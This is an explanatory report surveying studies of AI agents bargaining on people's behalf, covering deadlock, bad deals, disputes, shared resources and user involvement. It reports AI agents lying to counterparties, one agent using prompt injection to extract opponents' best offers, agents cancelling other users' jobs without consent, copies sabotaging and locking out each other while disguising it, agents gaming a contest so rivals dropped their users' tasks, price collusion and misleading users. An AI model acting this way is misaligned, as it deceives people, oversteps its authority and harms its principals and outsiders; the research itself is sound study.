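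Another agent, "Inject+Voss", used *prompt injection*, which means inserting text that a model treats as an instruction. It tricked opposing agents into revealing the best offers they would make. It ranked second in value claimed but in the bottom 12 percent for the impression it left. In one chair sale, the buyer's agent disclosed that it would pay $120, and Inject+Voss accepted that price at once, taking the whole surplus.

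This is deception, but the talk was short and polite and ended in a deal, so most of the usual measures of harshness, such as counts of threats and deadlocks, would miss it. The researchers did not test such tactics systematically, so the competition can't show how common or effective they would be against agents built to resist them.

### People as counterparties

In a smaller part of the project, people negotiated against the competition's agents. An early version of the paper reports 1,550 of these negotiations by 259 people, or about eight for each agent in the final round. The researchers estimated that they needed at least 100 per agent for a reliable ranking. They later listed the focus on talks between AI agents as a limitation of their results.

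The early version reports a correlation of 0.54 between agents' and people's ratings of their counterparties. In a later check, a model read transcripts of negotiations involving people and predicted how each person had rated the experience. Its predictions correlated with the real ratings at 0.58. This is evidence that AI ratings track human impressions to some extent, but it doesn't show that people walk away from a cold agent as often as AI agents do.

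The agents' own ratings also seem to depend little on manners. Among completed deals, 50 extra points of warmth raised the counterparty's rating by 0.02 points or less, on scores that averaged around 5.7. Agents mostly gave good ratings when they reached a deal and poor ones when they didn't. People may care more than these agents did about how the other side treated them.

The competition also had no group of people haggling over the same chair without agents, so it can't show whether the 32 percent deadlock rate in chair sales is higher or lower than it would have been if the entrants had bargained themselves.

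### Setting warmth and dominance directly

The round robin gave every agent the same set of opponents, so no agent did better by drawing easier ones. But it did not control for other differences between prompts. Entrants decided how warm to make their agents, and those who wrote warm prompts may also have written clearer ones.

The entire prompt for an agent called "Loser" was an instruction to be the worst negotiator possible, and the agent scored 0 for both warmth and dominance. In the published transcript, it refused to sell the chair for less than $200 and deadlocked. The analysis counts this as a cold agent failing to reach a deal, although the cause was its instruction to bargain badly. One agent among 197 has little influence on the results, but milder forms of bad advice could be common among the low-scoring prompts.

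Researchers could avoid this problem by setting the two traits themselves. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, propose giving otherwise identical agents a target level for each trait, such as 50 out of 100, and varying those levels in small steps. Researchers would use questionnaires and human ratings to check that the agents behaved as intended. The paper sets out a method and a research agenda but does not report an experiment.

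The proposed experiments would pair every style with every other and vary how good each side's alternatives are. Some agents would start warm and turn dominant partway through. Others would use the same style against both people and software, which would help fill the gap left by the competition.

Earlier research on people gives conflicting predictions about warmth. Vaccaro and Curhan cite one team that found it counterproductive in distributive bargaining, and another that found displays of positive emotion made deals more likely and won concessions. The competition suggests both could be right, since warmth can cost a negotiator money within a deal and still make a deal more likely. Vaccaro and Curhan also cite evidence that anger wins concessions only from people with poor alternatives, which fits Curhan's caveat about warmth.

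Setting the traits directly has its own problems. Vaccaro and Curhan note that going from 60 to 70 on the warmth scale may not change behaviour as much as going from 70 to 80, and that results may differ between models. If a colder prompt changes both an agent's tone and its prices, the method also wouldn't show which of them makes counterparties leave. To separate the two, researchers would need to fix the sequence of offers and vary only the wording. Mell and colleagues came close to this with their nice and nasty agents, whose manners made no difference to the scores.

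## Simulated markets of language models: deadlock and bad deals

Entrants in the MIT competition wrote their own mandates, but in most simulated markets researchers write plain mandates for both sides and let the models bargain with little coaching. These simulations need few enough resources that one project can compare a dozen models over thousands of negotiations.

An agent can fail its principal by holding out until it loses a good deal, or by yielding too easily and accepting terms it should have refused or could have improved. Several of these tests found more yielding than holding out, although people who worry about harsher bargaining mostly have holding out in mind.

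### Two limits, two models and a judge

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated sales of 50 products chosen at random from a list of 100 cars, electronic devices and homes. Both agents received the retail price. The seller's agent also received an estimate of the wholesale cost and instructions not to sell below it. The buyer's agent received a budget and instructions to refuse any price above it.

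The buyer's agent spoke first, and the two agents took turns. After each round, OpenAI's GPT-4o picked out the latest price and judged whether the buyer had accepted, refused or wanted to continue. If the talks reached 30 rounds, the software stopped them and recorded a refusal.

The researchers ran each sale with five budgets. For a Toyota Camry with a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated cost of $21,596, the budgets were $32,394, $26,995, $24,296, $21,596 and $17,277. Only one price satisfies both mandates when the budget is $21,596, and none does when it is $17,277, so the buyer's agent should then walk away. Each of nine models played both roles against every model, including itself, for a total of 20,250 negotiations.

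A judge that reads free text can misread a deal. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) avoids this by keeping binding offers separate from chat. But fixed formats can also cause problems. In *PieArena*, a benchmark based on MBA exercises, Claude Opus 4.5 gave valid final output only 68 percent of the time. The Claude models' invalid outputs were often correct contracts with added commentary.

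### Breached budgets and overpayment

The nine models in Zhu, Sun and colleagues' market date from 2025 or earlier. They range from OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, both strong at the time, to the much older GPT-3.5.

| Model | Purchases over budget | Sales below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |

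These figures are shares of all negotiations, so they understate how often agents overspent when money was tight. Because no agent exceeded either of the two largest budgets, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, must have overspent in about 20 percent of negotiations with the three smaller budgets. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes an agent that had $500 to spend on a $1,000 iPhone and bought it for $900.

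Large budgets caused a different problem by letting buyers' agents overpay. Some sellers' agents asked early on how much the buyer could spend, and many buyers' agents told them. The sellers' agents then based their prices on that figure, even when it was above the retail price, and the buyers' agents accepted. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 did not overpay in this way.

Buyers' agents also tended to accept a price as soon as it fell within the budget, although their instructions were to get the lowest price possible. Average discounts were almost 9 percentage points smaller with the budget that produced the least haggling than with the one that produced the most. Zhu, Sun and colleagues conclude that tight budgets stimulate bargaining, but some of the gap arises because a tight budget rules out small discounts. For example, a buyer that keeps to a $24,296 budget for the Camry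 can only buy it at a discount of 10 percent or more, however it bargains.

### Talks that should have ended sooner

*The Automated but Risky Game* defines "deadlock" as a negotiation that reaches 30 rounds without a deal or a clear refusal. Deadlock was most common when weak models were buying on low budgets, and Qwen2.5-7B was especially prone to it. Buying agents often kept asking for a discount after the seller had stated its minimum.

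Many of these talks had no bargaining zone, so the agents lost no surplus by failing to agree, but they wasted computing time by not walking away. These cases are little evidence of whether agents miss good deals by being too tough.

The sellers' results are more informative about toughness. GPT-4o-mini made the largest profit per sale but closed few sales, while GPT-3.5 and the Qwen models closed many but made little on each. GPT-4.1 better balanced profit per sale against number of sales and made about 13 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5.

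### When one side has the stronger agent

To measure the effect of a gap in strength between agents, the researchers compared 39 cases in which every pairing of interest had reached a deal. Compared with a baseline of DeepSeek-R1 on both sides, buyers with a weaker agent paid 1 to 2 percent more, and sellers with a weaker agent received 7 to 14 percent less.

Stanford HAI describes the sellers' loss as up to 14 percent of profit, but the underlying figures are prices, and the loss of profit could be much larger. At the average discounts in these cases, the Camry would sell for about $25,350 between two DeepSeek-R1 agents and $22,310 with GPT-3.5 as the seller. The seller's profit would fall roughly 80 percent, from about $3,750 to $710.

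Newer models rarely miss a possible deal in this kind of test, but they still differ in the terms they get. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents against a scripted counterparty with a hidden limit, urgency and bargaining stance. It scored talks with a bargaining zone separately from talks without one, so an agent could not improve its results by agreeing to everything. The leading models closed nearly all the possible deals but captured different shares of the surplus.

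### Procurement agents compared with an equilibrium

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in a more complicated game. A buyer and a seller negotiate the size of an order and the total payment. Each unit costs the seller $30 to make, and the buyer can resell it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether customers will want about 80 units or about 40. The prompts gave both agents the rules and payoffs but no strategy.

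The benchmark is a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, in which each side makes the best move it can given its beliefs about the other, and updates those beliefs as the other side acts. When the seller opens, it offers a contract that only a high-demand buyer would accept. If the buyer refuses, the seller learns that demand is low, and they agree on the buyer's counteroffer in the second round. When the buyer opens, the seller learns the demand from the size of the proposed order, and they agree at once. Negotiations in this equilibrium take 1.25 rounds on average.

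Each of the nine models first bargained against a copy of itself. They reached agreement in 98.9 percent of talks but took an average of 2.98 rounds. If delay is ignored, they captured 95.4 percent of the possible surplus. But each side's gain shrank with every round, at a rate given in the prompts. For the most patient agents the rate was 10 percent, so a gain of $1,000 in the first round was worth $810 in the third. After this adjustment, the models captured only 66 percent. Delay alone cost between 21 and 34 percent of the possible surplus, depending on how patient the two sides were.

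That loss depends on an artificial penalty for delay. Models can exchange several offers in seconds, and few goods lose a tenth of their value in that time. The paper treats the discounted figures as a stress test.

The strongest models took longer than the weakest, 3.25 rounds against 2.75, but found better contracts, so extra rounds were not always a sign of stubbornness. Ignoring delay, the strongest models captured 98.9 percent of the surplus and the weakest captured 91.0 percent. In some pairings, however, a model did earn more by holding out. GPT-5.2 earned an average of $931 when selling to the weaker GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini earned $680 when selling to GPT-5.2. Agreement also took longer when GPT-5.2 was the seller.

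#### Contracts that lose money

The prompts told agents to refuse any contract that would lose them money, but one side accepted an expected loss in 138 of the 2,160 talks in the main experiment. Only 24 talks ended without a deal, so loss-making contracts were almost six times as common as deadlock.

Almost all of these contracts involved the weakest group of models, which accepted a loss in 19.2 percent of talks. The rate was 0.6 percent for mid-range models and zero for the strongest. Within the weakest group, the two models that do not reason step by step before answering had much higher rates (36 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 20 percent for Qwen2.5-14B) than the one that does (3 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash).

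In most of the errors, buyers overestimated their revenue. A low-demand buyer expects to sell at most about 40 units, for $2,400, so a contract that costs $2,500 loses money however many units it includes. The agents often made such mistakes while using confident strategic language.

Before counting delay, the models fell 4.6 percentage points short of the possible surplus. Poor terms in otherwise sound deals accounted for 2.9 points, failed talks for 1.1 and loss-making deals for 0.6. The 0.6 figure understates the harm to the principal who signs a bad contract, because much of that loss is the counterparty's gain and cancels out in the total.

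#### Patience as part of the mandate

The patience that the prompts assigned to each agent affected the division of surplus far more than the strength of its model. Buyers received 71 percent of the surplus on average when they were patient and sellers were not, and 40 percent when sellers had the largest advantage in patience. In equilibrium, these shares would be about 91 and 13 percent, so the models took less advantage of an impatient counterparty than fully rational bargainers would have.

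A principal can also overstate or understate its patience in the agent's prompt. When the buyer lost little by waiting, five of the nine models earned more as buyers if their prompts understated the buyer's patience, even though an agent that seems more patient might be expected to get better terms. A principal therefore cannot assume that a tougher setting will produce a better result without testing it on the model in question.

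### Anchors, concessions and lies

In NegotiationArena (2024), an early platform for testing models' bargaining tactics, behavioural cues raised agents' payoffs by up to 20 percent. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cite that result in *LLM Rationalis?* and examine more closely how models move from their opening offers to a deal. They had four small OpenAI models each bargain against itself over a house. The seller wanted at least $225,000 and the buyer could pay at most $235,000. Data from an earlier experiment showed how people handled the same sale.

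People usually settled at about $230,000, the middle of the bargaining zone, and their offers centred on the same figure. When the models acted as buyers, their offers centred on $225,000. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically bought at that price, which gave the buyer the whole surplus. Sellers' agents often revealed their minimum price early, against their instructions.

The buyer prompts printed in Shah and colleagues' paper give $225,000 as the target price. At least with those prompts, a buyer agent that keeps returning to this figure may be following its instructions. Shah and colleagues instead interpret the fixation as a failure to work out what the other side would accept.

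The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each side's offers and used it to calculate a rigidity index, the share of the negotiation that falls outside the period of fastest concessions. If a bargainer makes most of its concessions in two of six turns, the index is about 0.67. People scored between 0.60 and 0.72, while GPT-4.1-mini scored almost zero as a buyer.

GPT-4.1-mini typically paid the lowest price the seller could accept, so the seller's agent was the one that gave in. The paper nevertheless interprets GPT-4.1-mini's low score on the index as a sign that it gave in too easily. The index measures when a bargainer makes concessions and is a poor guide to how much it concedes.

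Bargaining power also had little effect on the models. In one version of the prompt, the seller wanted to get rid of the house "come what may" during a recession. In another, the buyer had good alternatives and was in no hurry. When the prompts included details of the house and the local market, GPT-4.1-nano's median price was $235,000 in both versions. Such an agent will not necessarily bargain more softly when its principal describes a weak position.

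Invented alternatives, such as a nonexistent rival offer, were uncommon, making up 7 percent of the tactics labelled for o4-mini and 3 percent for people. *LLM Rationalis?* also concludes that better models do not negotiate better, but four small models are a poor basis for that claim, and *PieArena* contradicts it.

*PieArena* tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Another language model checked their messages for lies without knowing who wrote them. The lie rate was 11 percent for Grok 4, 34 percent for GPT-5.2 and 40 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Grok 4 still got competitive results, so a model could bargain well without lying often.

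Lying was often more common when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lying rate rose from 23 percent in exercises with several issues to 50 percent in price haggling, and o4-mini-high's rose from 6 to 47 percent. The paper suggests that a bargainer with only a price to discuss relies on claims the other side cannot check, about costs, deadlines and rival quotes.

Agents that lied more than their counterparties also took a larger share of the surplus. The difference was modest, about 2 percentage points for a one-standard-deviation lead in lying. This is a correlation, so it does not show that lying caused the gain. But on this evidence, a principal who cares only about the price has little reason to look for an honest agent.

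### Which failure is more common

The next table compares the rates of deadlock and bad deals in tests where both were reported. All figures are shares of negotiations, except PieArena's bad-deal rate, which is a share of agreements checked against each side's alternative.

| Test and models | Bad deal accepted | No deal although one was possible |
|---|---|---|
| *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, weakest group | 19.2% | 3.2% |
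| *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, strongest group | 0% | 0% |
| *PieArena*, range across 13 models | 0–5% | 3.5–21.1% |

Weak models in the procurement game mostly yielded, while the models in PieArena mostly failed to agree. Part of the difference comes from how PieArena chose its models. It started with 326 and removed those that could not reliably walk away when no good deal existed, so the models most likely to accept any deal never entered the rankings. Its talks also lasted at most six rounds, compared with ten in the procurement game.

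Both failures were uncommon among the stronger models of late 2025, which newer models have since replaced. GPT-5 missed a deal in about 4 percent of its PieArena talks. The strongest models in the procurement game missed no deals, including in 1,440 further talks between models from different companies. Capable agents do not seem especially prone to deadlock when they are simply told to get good terms.

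The same model can also perform differently depending on its mandate and task. GPT-4o-mini kept to buyers' budgets better than any other model in Zhu, Sun and colleagues' market, but it often accepted losses in the procurement game. Much of the difference probably comes from the arithmetic, since checking a price against a budget takes one comparison, while checking a procurement contract requires estimating how many units the buyer will sell.

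The same model ran every agent in the MIT competition, where 32 percent of chair sales deadlocked. In the main procurement experiment, that model missed a deal in at most about 10 percent of its talks. The entrants' instructions may have made their agents more stubborn, but the games also differed, and an agent in the MIT competition could leave for a store with a known price.

These tests show that ordinary details of a mandate can push an agent towards a bad deal or a deadlock. A generous budget encouraged early acceptance, while a budget below the seller's cost left weak agents haggling pointlessly. No test randomly assigned a harsh or gentle mandate to otherwise identical agents. The safest arrangement for a consumer is probably a firm limit that software checks before any deal becomes binding, plus a separate instruction to seek a better price, because the limit alone would not stop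 an agent from settling too soon.

### Missing principals, matching models and turn limits

Researchers wrote the agents' mandates in these simulations, and no real person delegated the bargaining, owned the car or needed the house. The results therefore cannot show whether agents bargain more harshly than the people they would represent. The human data in *LLM Rationalis?* come from unrelated people, and PieArena's come from business students at one university.

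Tests in which a model bargains with a copy of itself are also hard to interpret. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max won 91 percent of the surplus as a buyer in such talks, but only about 60 percent when it bought from the leading OpenAI and Google models. It kept just 27 percent when it sold to those models, so much of its success as a buyer against itself came from how easily it gave way as a seller.

A scripted counterparty, as in *TERMS-Bench*, avoids this problem because every agent faces the same opponent. But a script follows fixed rules, whereas a real person might take offence, change their mind or tell others about the experience. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) found that structured protocols produced better results than free chat, and warns that differences in models and set-up make studies hard to compare.

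A turn limit can itself cause a deadlock. Suppose the bicycle seller opens at $80 and comes down by $5 a round, while the buyer opens at $30 and goes up by $3. After six rounds they are at $55 and $45. A test with a six-round limit would record a deadlock, even though the same two agents would agree in the eighth round if the limit were ten, at a price that suits both.

A round limit can also hide an agent's wish to leave the talks. In the procurement game, talks ended only when someone accepted an offer or the tenth round passed, and a failed negotiation paid nothing. An agent could refuse every offer but could not leave for a better deal elsewhere. The 98.9 percent agreement rate is therefore a poor forecast for markets where the other side has alternatives. Researchers could learn more from failed talks by recording whether offers were still converging at the end and by rerunning those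 talks with a higher limit.

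## Escalation after a refusal or over shared resources

A buyer whose agent walks away from an overpriced chair can buy another elsewhere, but someone who has already paid for the wrong chair cannot leave so easily. If the seller refuses a refund, the next message is often a harsher demand. In *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution*, Rakshit, Hale and colleagues (2025) call this a *dispute*, in which one party makes a claim, the other rejects it, and their existing relationship is at risk. They cite earlier research in which anger won concessions in ordinary bargaining but provoked retaliation in disputes. Most simulated markets stop at the refusal, so their deadlock rates reveal little about what would have happened next.

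### The conflict spiral

In a *conflict spiral*, each side answers the other's last move with a harsher one. Rakshit and colleagues studied 2,025 text conversations in which people played a buyer and a seller disputing a basketball jersey. Buyers were told that they had ordered a Kobe Bryant jersey for a sick nephew and received something else, while sellers were told that the order had been for a generic jersey. In the scenario, each side had also posted a bad review of the other.

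In one conversation, the seller offered a $50 refund on a $75 jersey and wanted an apology. The buyer insisted on a full refund, refused to apologize and mentioned a screenshot of the listing. The seller called the buyer a liar and threatened to update the bad review. The buyer threatened to publish the screenshot, and the seller threatened to report the buyer for fraud. The buyer then announced a report to the Attorney General and a consumer protection bureau, and the seller walked away.

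The two started only $25 apart on the refund. Within ten messages, they had moved from making offers to threatening official action, the dispute had grown to include who was lying, and public authorities were about to get involved. Each threat was only slightly more serious than the one before, so neither side had to decide to start a fight.

Nineteen percent of these disputes ended without resolution, compared with 3 percent in an earlier set of ordinary negotiations. The failure rate was 33 percent in the most frustrated quarter of conversations and 6 percent in the least frustrated quarter. People reported their frustration afterwards, so the failure itself may have affected some of their answers.

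### What an agent could add or take away

Language models often match the tone of the text they respond to, which is risky in a dispute. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026) cites research suggesting that mirroring cooperative moves helps people settle, but mirroring competitive moves can lead to a destructive spiral.

Agents also don't get tired, so an argument over $25 can go on long after a person would have dropped it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that shared a job queue and had no other way to coordinate. In one run, they sent the queue 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 of them.

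An agent could make this worse by taking its instructions literally. A buyer who asks an agent to "get a full refund" probably doesn't want a month of legal threats over the last $25, but the request doesn't specify when to stop.

On the other hand, an agent has no pride to defend, and developers generally train their models to be polite. It can answer an insult with a new offer, which is hard for an angry person. The first results on how much this helps are not very reassuring. In *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) had four language models each play both sides of the jersey dispute 250 times. All four expressed more anger than people did, roughly 1.6 to 2.3 times as much on the researchers' scale.

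However, angry wording did not reliably predict which models walked away. Claude 3.7 Sonnet expressed the most anger and almost never left, while 53 percent of Gemini 2.0 Flash's disputes ended in a walk-away. The prompts also gave the models personalities and the role of an aggrieved buyer or seller, so they may have expressed anger only because the role called for it. An agent writing for a customer has a different role, and all four models are now old.

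Zhou, Chen and Li (2026), in *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, tried to measure escalation directly. Two agents, one representing self-driving cars and the other cars with human drivers, had five rounds to divide the road. The researchers recorded an escalation whenever one agent sent a pushy or dismissive message and the other responded by raising its demand. This happened in all 330 talks that failed, but in only 2.7 percent of the 750 that succeeded.

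The experiment's rules partly explain that contrast. The agents agreed once their demands added up to no more than the whole road, so raising a demand delayed agreement. Failed talks also always ran for five rounds, which left more time for an escalation to occur. After a pushy message, agents in successful talks lowered their demands more often than agents in failed talks, sometimes while still arguing. An agent can apparently stop an escalation by lowering its demand, even if its tone stays combative. The experiment used one small model, Gemma 3 12B, both to run the agents and to classify their messages, so other models may behave differently.

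### Institutions that refuse to move

Many consumers will first use a bargaining agent against a company that has already refused them something. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tests personal agents in such cases with SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a set of 252 scenarios that include refunds, insurance claims and rent renewals. In one, the agent represents Ethan, who owes a hospital $5,450. The agent can agree to pay up to $2,650 without asking him, needs his approval for amounts between $2,650 and $3,600, and must never agree to more. It also must not mention his recent inheritance.

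The counterparty follows a script, and each situation has seven versions with different tactics. When it *lowballs*, it opens with an extreme offer and concedes slowly. When an institution *stonewalls*, it says that its offer is final and falsely claims that nobody else can review the case. It ignores all evidence until the agent asks for a review.

Liu's main measure is *faithful success*, which requires the agent to reach a deal within its mandate if one is possible and make no deal otherwise. The agent must also stay within its authority and keep its principal's secrets, including the reservation value (the worst terms the principal would accept). With a cooperative counterparty, 17 open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) averaged 38 percent. Lowballing by the counterparty reduced faithful success by 7 percentage points, and stonewalling reduced it by 9. False deadlines and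 invented policy limits made no clear difference.

The two effective tactics, lowballing and stonewalling, seem to cause harm in different ways. The share of episodes with a breach of duty, such as revealing the principal's limit, rose by 6 percentage points under lowballing but only 3 under stonewalling. Most of the harm from stonewalling therefore came from deals that agents missed without breaking any rule.

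When an institution stonewalled, agents asked for a supervisor or a similar review in 56 percent of episodes, with rates from 7 to 75 percent across models. Liu calls this "escalation", but the agents were not taking the dispute to an outside body, and asking for a supervisor need not be hostile. Liu scores it as diligence, so a higher rate is better. The agents' problem in these cases was giving up too soon. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, asked in only 30 percent of these episodes, and stonewalling cut its faithful success from 59 to 23 percent.

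A simple program that never conceded did worse than most of the language models. The counterparty walked out in 97 percent of episodes, and the program's faithful success rate was 13 percent, mostly from situations where no deal was the right result.

Walking out is also the harshest response the scripted counterparty can give to an agent's behaviour. It never answers a threat with a more serious one, so the benchmark can measure whether an agent persists but not whether its persistence would lead both sides to escalate. Liu did not test the leading commercial models, which might be more persistent.

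### When a threatened complaint is fair

In one of Liu's transcripts, an agent running on Gemma 4 26B disputed a bill with an internet provider that had offered a $140 credit. The agent asked for $165 and said its client would file a formal complaint with the state unless they agreed on at least $145. The provider settled at $145. The threat gained little because the same message revealed the client's limit, and the script makes the provider offer exactly that amount once it knows the limit.

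Complaining to a regulator is a right, and regulators exist partly to help customers whose bargaining power is weak. A threat to complain is still a contentious tactic. Whether it is also a fair one depends on facts that the message alone doesn't reveal:

- whether the principal would really complain, or the agent invented the plan
- whether the evidence supports the complaint
- whether the complaint is about the matter in dispute

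Ethan's mandate meets the first condition, because it names a formal billing audit as his fallback. An agent that mentions the audit is describing his real alternative to a deal. If it threatened to report the hospital for tax fraud without evidence, it would be bluffing in Ethan's name and could expose him to legal trouble. Offering to drop a genuine complaint in return for something unrelated could also expose him to legal trouble.

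A study that only counts threats will group honest customers with bluffers. To tell them apart, researchers would need to compare each threat with the agent's mandate and the evidence, as they would for claimed fixed positions. Agents could also make fair complaints much more common, since an agent can write in seconds what would take a person an evening. That would help customers who now give up, but it could also overwhelm regulators with minor cases.

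### Agents that share a resource

Agents can interfere with each other even when nobody has refused anything. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies groups of simulated users who draw on the same limited resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. The agents do not exchange price offers, and some can change the shared resource without anyone else's agreement.

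The researchers compared one agent that served all users with teams in which each user had their own agent. The table gives results for teams that could exchange messages, as a percentage of the best possible result. For the clinic, the figure is the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing their appointment.

| Shared resource | Claude Opus 5: one agent for all, then one each | Claude Sonnet 5: one agent for all, then one each |
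|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64%, then 30% | 32%, then 12% |
| Queue for code changes | 92%, then 81% | 93%, then 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3%, then 70.5% | 74.2%, then 65.3% |

In a fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user in each group had a particular request. A single agent met that request about twice as often as a team of agents did.

Part of the loss came from agents stalling. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. No agent took responsibility for deciding whose work mattered most. Adding a lead agent with instructions to rank jobs by value solved this in teams of four and eight, which then did better than a single agent serving everyone.

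Other agents were too forceful. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually had higher group scores, presumably because it freed up budget for more valuable work. Judging agents by group scores alone would therefore make the interference look like an improvement.

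In the meal and trip groups, between 65 and 77 percent of team runs included at least one *override*, an edit that went against the user's request, such as removing a dish they had asked for. The agent placing the order had often not seen the request, so an override was not necessarily aggressive. Other agents had sent the request in at least 94 percent of completed runs, but it reached the ordering agent's context (the text it works from) in time in only 47 to 67 percent. Agents honoured the request far more often when it was in their context.

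Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with software that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams then honoured 73 percent of the requests, compared with 46 percent when the researchers reran the same cases without the block.

These comparisons don't show whether people sharing the same budget would have done better. Using a single agent for everyone also isn't an obvious remedy in haggling, where it would have to represent both a buyer who wants a low price and a seller who wants a high one.

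### Incompatible mandates

Anthropic gave three copies of a Claude model access to the same machine and asked each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. At first, none of the copies knew about the others. With every model Anthropic tested, the copies soon wrongly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage each other's work and disguise what they were doing, using increasingly aggressive methods.

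How the conflict ended depended on the model. Some runs ended when one agent locked the others out, some when all but one gave up, and some in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were not settled within the four hours. With the more capable Mythos 5, 98 percent ended in a truce, though agents sometimes locked out their rivals first and later reversed the lockout. Anthropic concludes that greater ability lets agents use force sooner and does not by itself make them more cooperative.

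A truce between agents is not always good for their users either. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which programming language performed best, and the losers dropped the task their users had given them. The agent working in Rust had looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would favour Rust. The three agents could not all complete their tasks, so it would have been better to refer the conflict to their users. In many of the runs that ended well, the agents asked for a human to step in.

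The experiment shows how quickly agents can escalate when each has a fixed goal and the power to damage the others' work. Bargaining agents rarely have that power. A buyer's agent usually can't disable the seller's agent over a bad offer, but it can still make the same mistake about motives, for example by treating a slow reply as a tactic.

Simulated military crises also suggest that an agent's mandate affects whether it escalates. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models led nuclear powers through 21 games. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, and no model accommodated its opponent or withdrew. By contrast, the newest of these wargames, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, September 2026), found that models avoided war in a border crisis until one side was ordered to resolve the dispute on its own terms, after which nuclear weapons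 were used. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in more than one way. Such results transfer weakly to bargaining, because all of Payne's games ended with a winner and a loser, whereas a sale can benefit both sides. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) also cites evidence that rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, can change a model's decisions. *Position* (Matlin, 2026) warns that when a language model also decides the consequences of each move, the escalation can come from that model's rulings.

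### Agents that compete too little

Agents can also cooperate in ways that harm others. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell the same product, which each bought wholesale for 10, and told them to maximize their own profit. In theory, each seller can win all the customers by slightly undercutting the others, so the price should fall close to 10. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without the channel, they used the public listings to match each other's prices exactly.

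Matching prices are weaker evidence of collusion than an explicit agreement, because competing sellers with equal costs would also end up charging the same price. Colluding sellers would charge a price further above cost. If the sellers all hold out for 14 instead of competing down to 10, a hundred customers pay 400 more in total.

Colluding agents look gentle by the usual measures because they make no threats and reach agreement with each other, but the buyers who pay for that agreement have no part in it. Collusion would also undermine one of the main benefits that economists expect from cheap agents, because a tenant gains little from talking to ten landlords at once if the landlords' agents all hold to the same rent. A test of whether agents bargain too harshly should therefore also check how much their cooperation harms people outside the talks.

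### Bargaining with the same party again

Tenants, employees and suppliers bargain with the same people repeatedly, and resentment over one deal could make them bargain harder in the next. Few studies follow the same parties across repeated deals. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) notes that negotiation benchmarks usually evaluate a single session. In its own test, an agent runs a business for a simulated year and haggles with the same suppliers many times. The suppliers' prompts include their past deals, but each supplier's minimum price stays the same, so a supplier cannot raise it to punish an agent that was harsh last time. The test mainly measures whether the agent uses what it has learned to get a better price.

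*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) comes closer to testing whether past conduct matters. The same agents go through a series of negotiations over several issues and vote on every proposal. Trust formed in one negotiation can influence votes in the next, so an agent that won too much the first time might get no support for its later proposals.

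## What changes when the user stays involved

In most of these simulations, an agent received its mandate and then bargained alone. A real principal can stay in touch, answer questions and refuse the final terms. When Pan and colleagues tested this with simulated users, agents bargained harder with a user involved, although one might expect the user to restrain them. Some agents also misled the user.

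### The same negotiation with and without a user

The PRESENT framework runs each negotiation in two versions. In the version without a user, the agent's prompt lists the preferences of the person it represents. In the other, the agent has to learn them from a user, who advises it before the talks, answers its questions and must approve any deal. The user, played by the language model GPT-5.6 Terra, sees its agent's reports but not the messages between the two agents. The counterparty's agent has no user in either version.

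Five of the seven games are about money: splitting $100, selling a widget, a car or a bicycle, and setting an engineer's hourly rate. In the other two, the parties divide camping supplies or a set of books, hats and balls, and each party values the items differently. Eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek each played every version of every game 100 times against a copy of themselves, 11,200 runs in total.

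### Better terms and firmer positions

Payoffs for the side with a user rose by 13.7 percent on average. Pan and colleagues calculate each change as a share of the highest average payoff in the game, not of what the agent earned without the user. For example, a rise in an agent's average share of the $100 from $50 to $67.50 would count as a gain of 26 percent, because $17.50 is 26 percent of $67.50. The gain did average 26 percent in the $100 game. It was 36 percent in the widget sale but only 1 percent in the car sale, and the two games with several issues showed no clear gain.

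In the money games, a better deal for one side is a worse deal for the other, so these gains came largely at the expense of people whose agents worked alone. If users on both sides were involved, both could gain only if fewer talks failed.

Pan and colleagues do not report how many talks failed, so we can't tell from their results whether a user's involvement causes or prevents deadlock. A failed talk counts as zero in six of the games and as 5 points in the camping game. Where it counts as zero, an average of $67.50 could come from a deal at that amount every time, or from $75 deals in 90 percent of talks and no deal in the rest.

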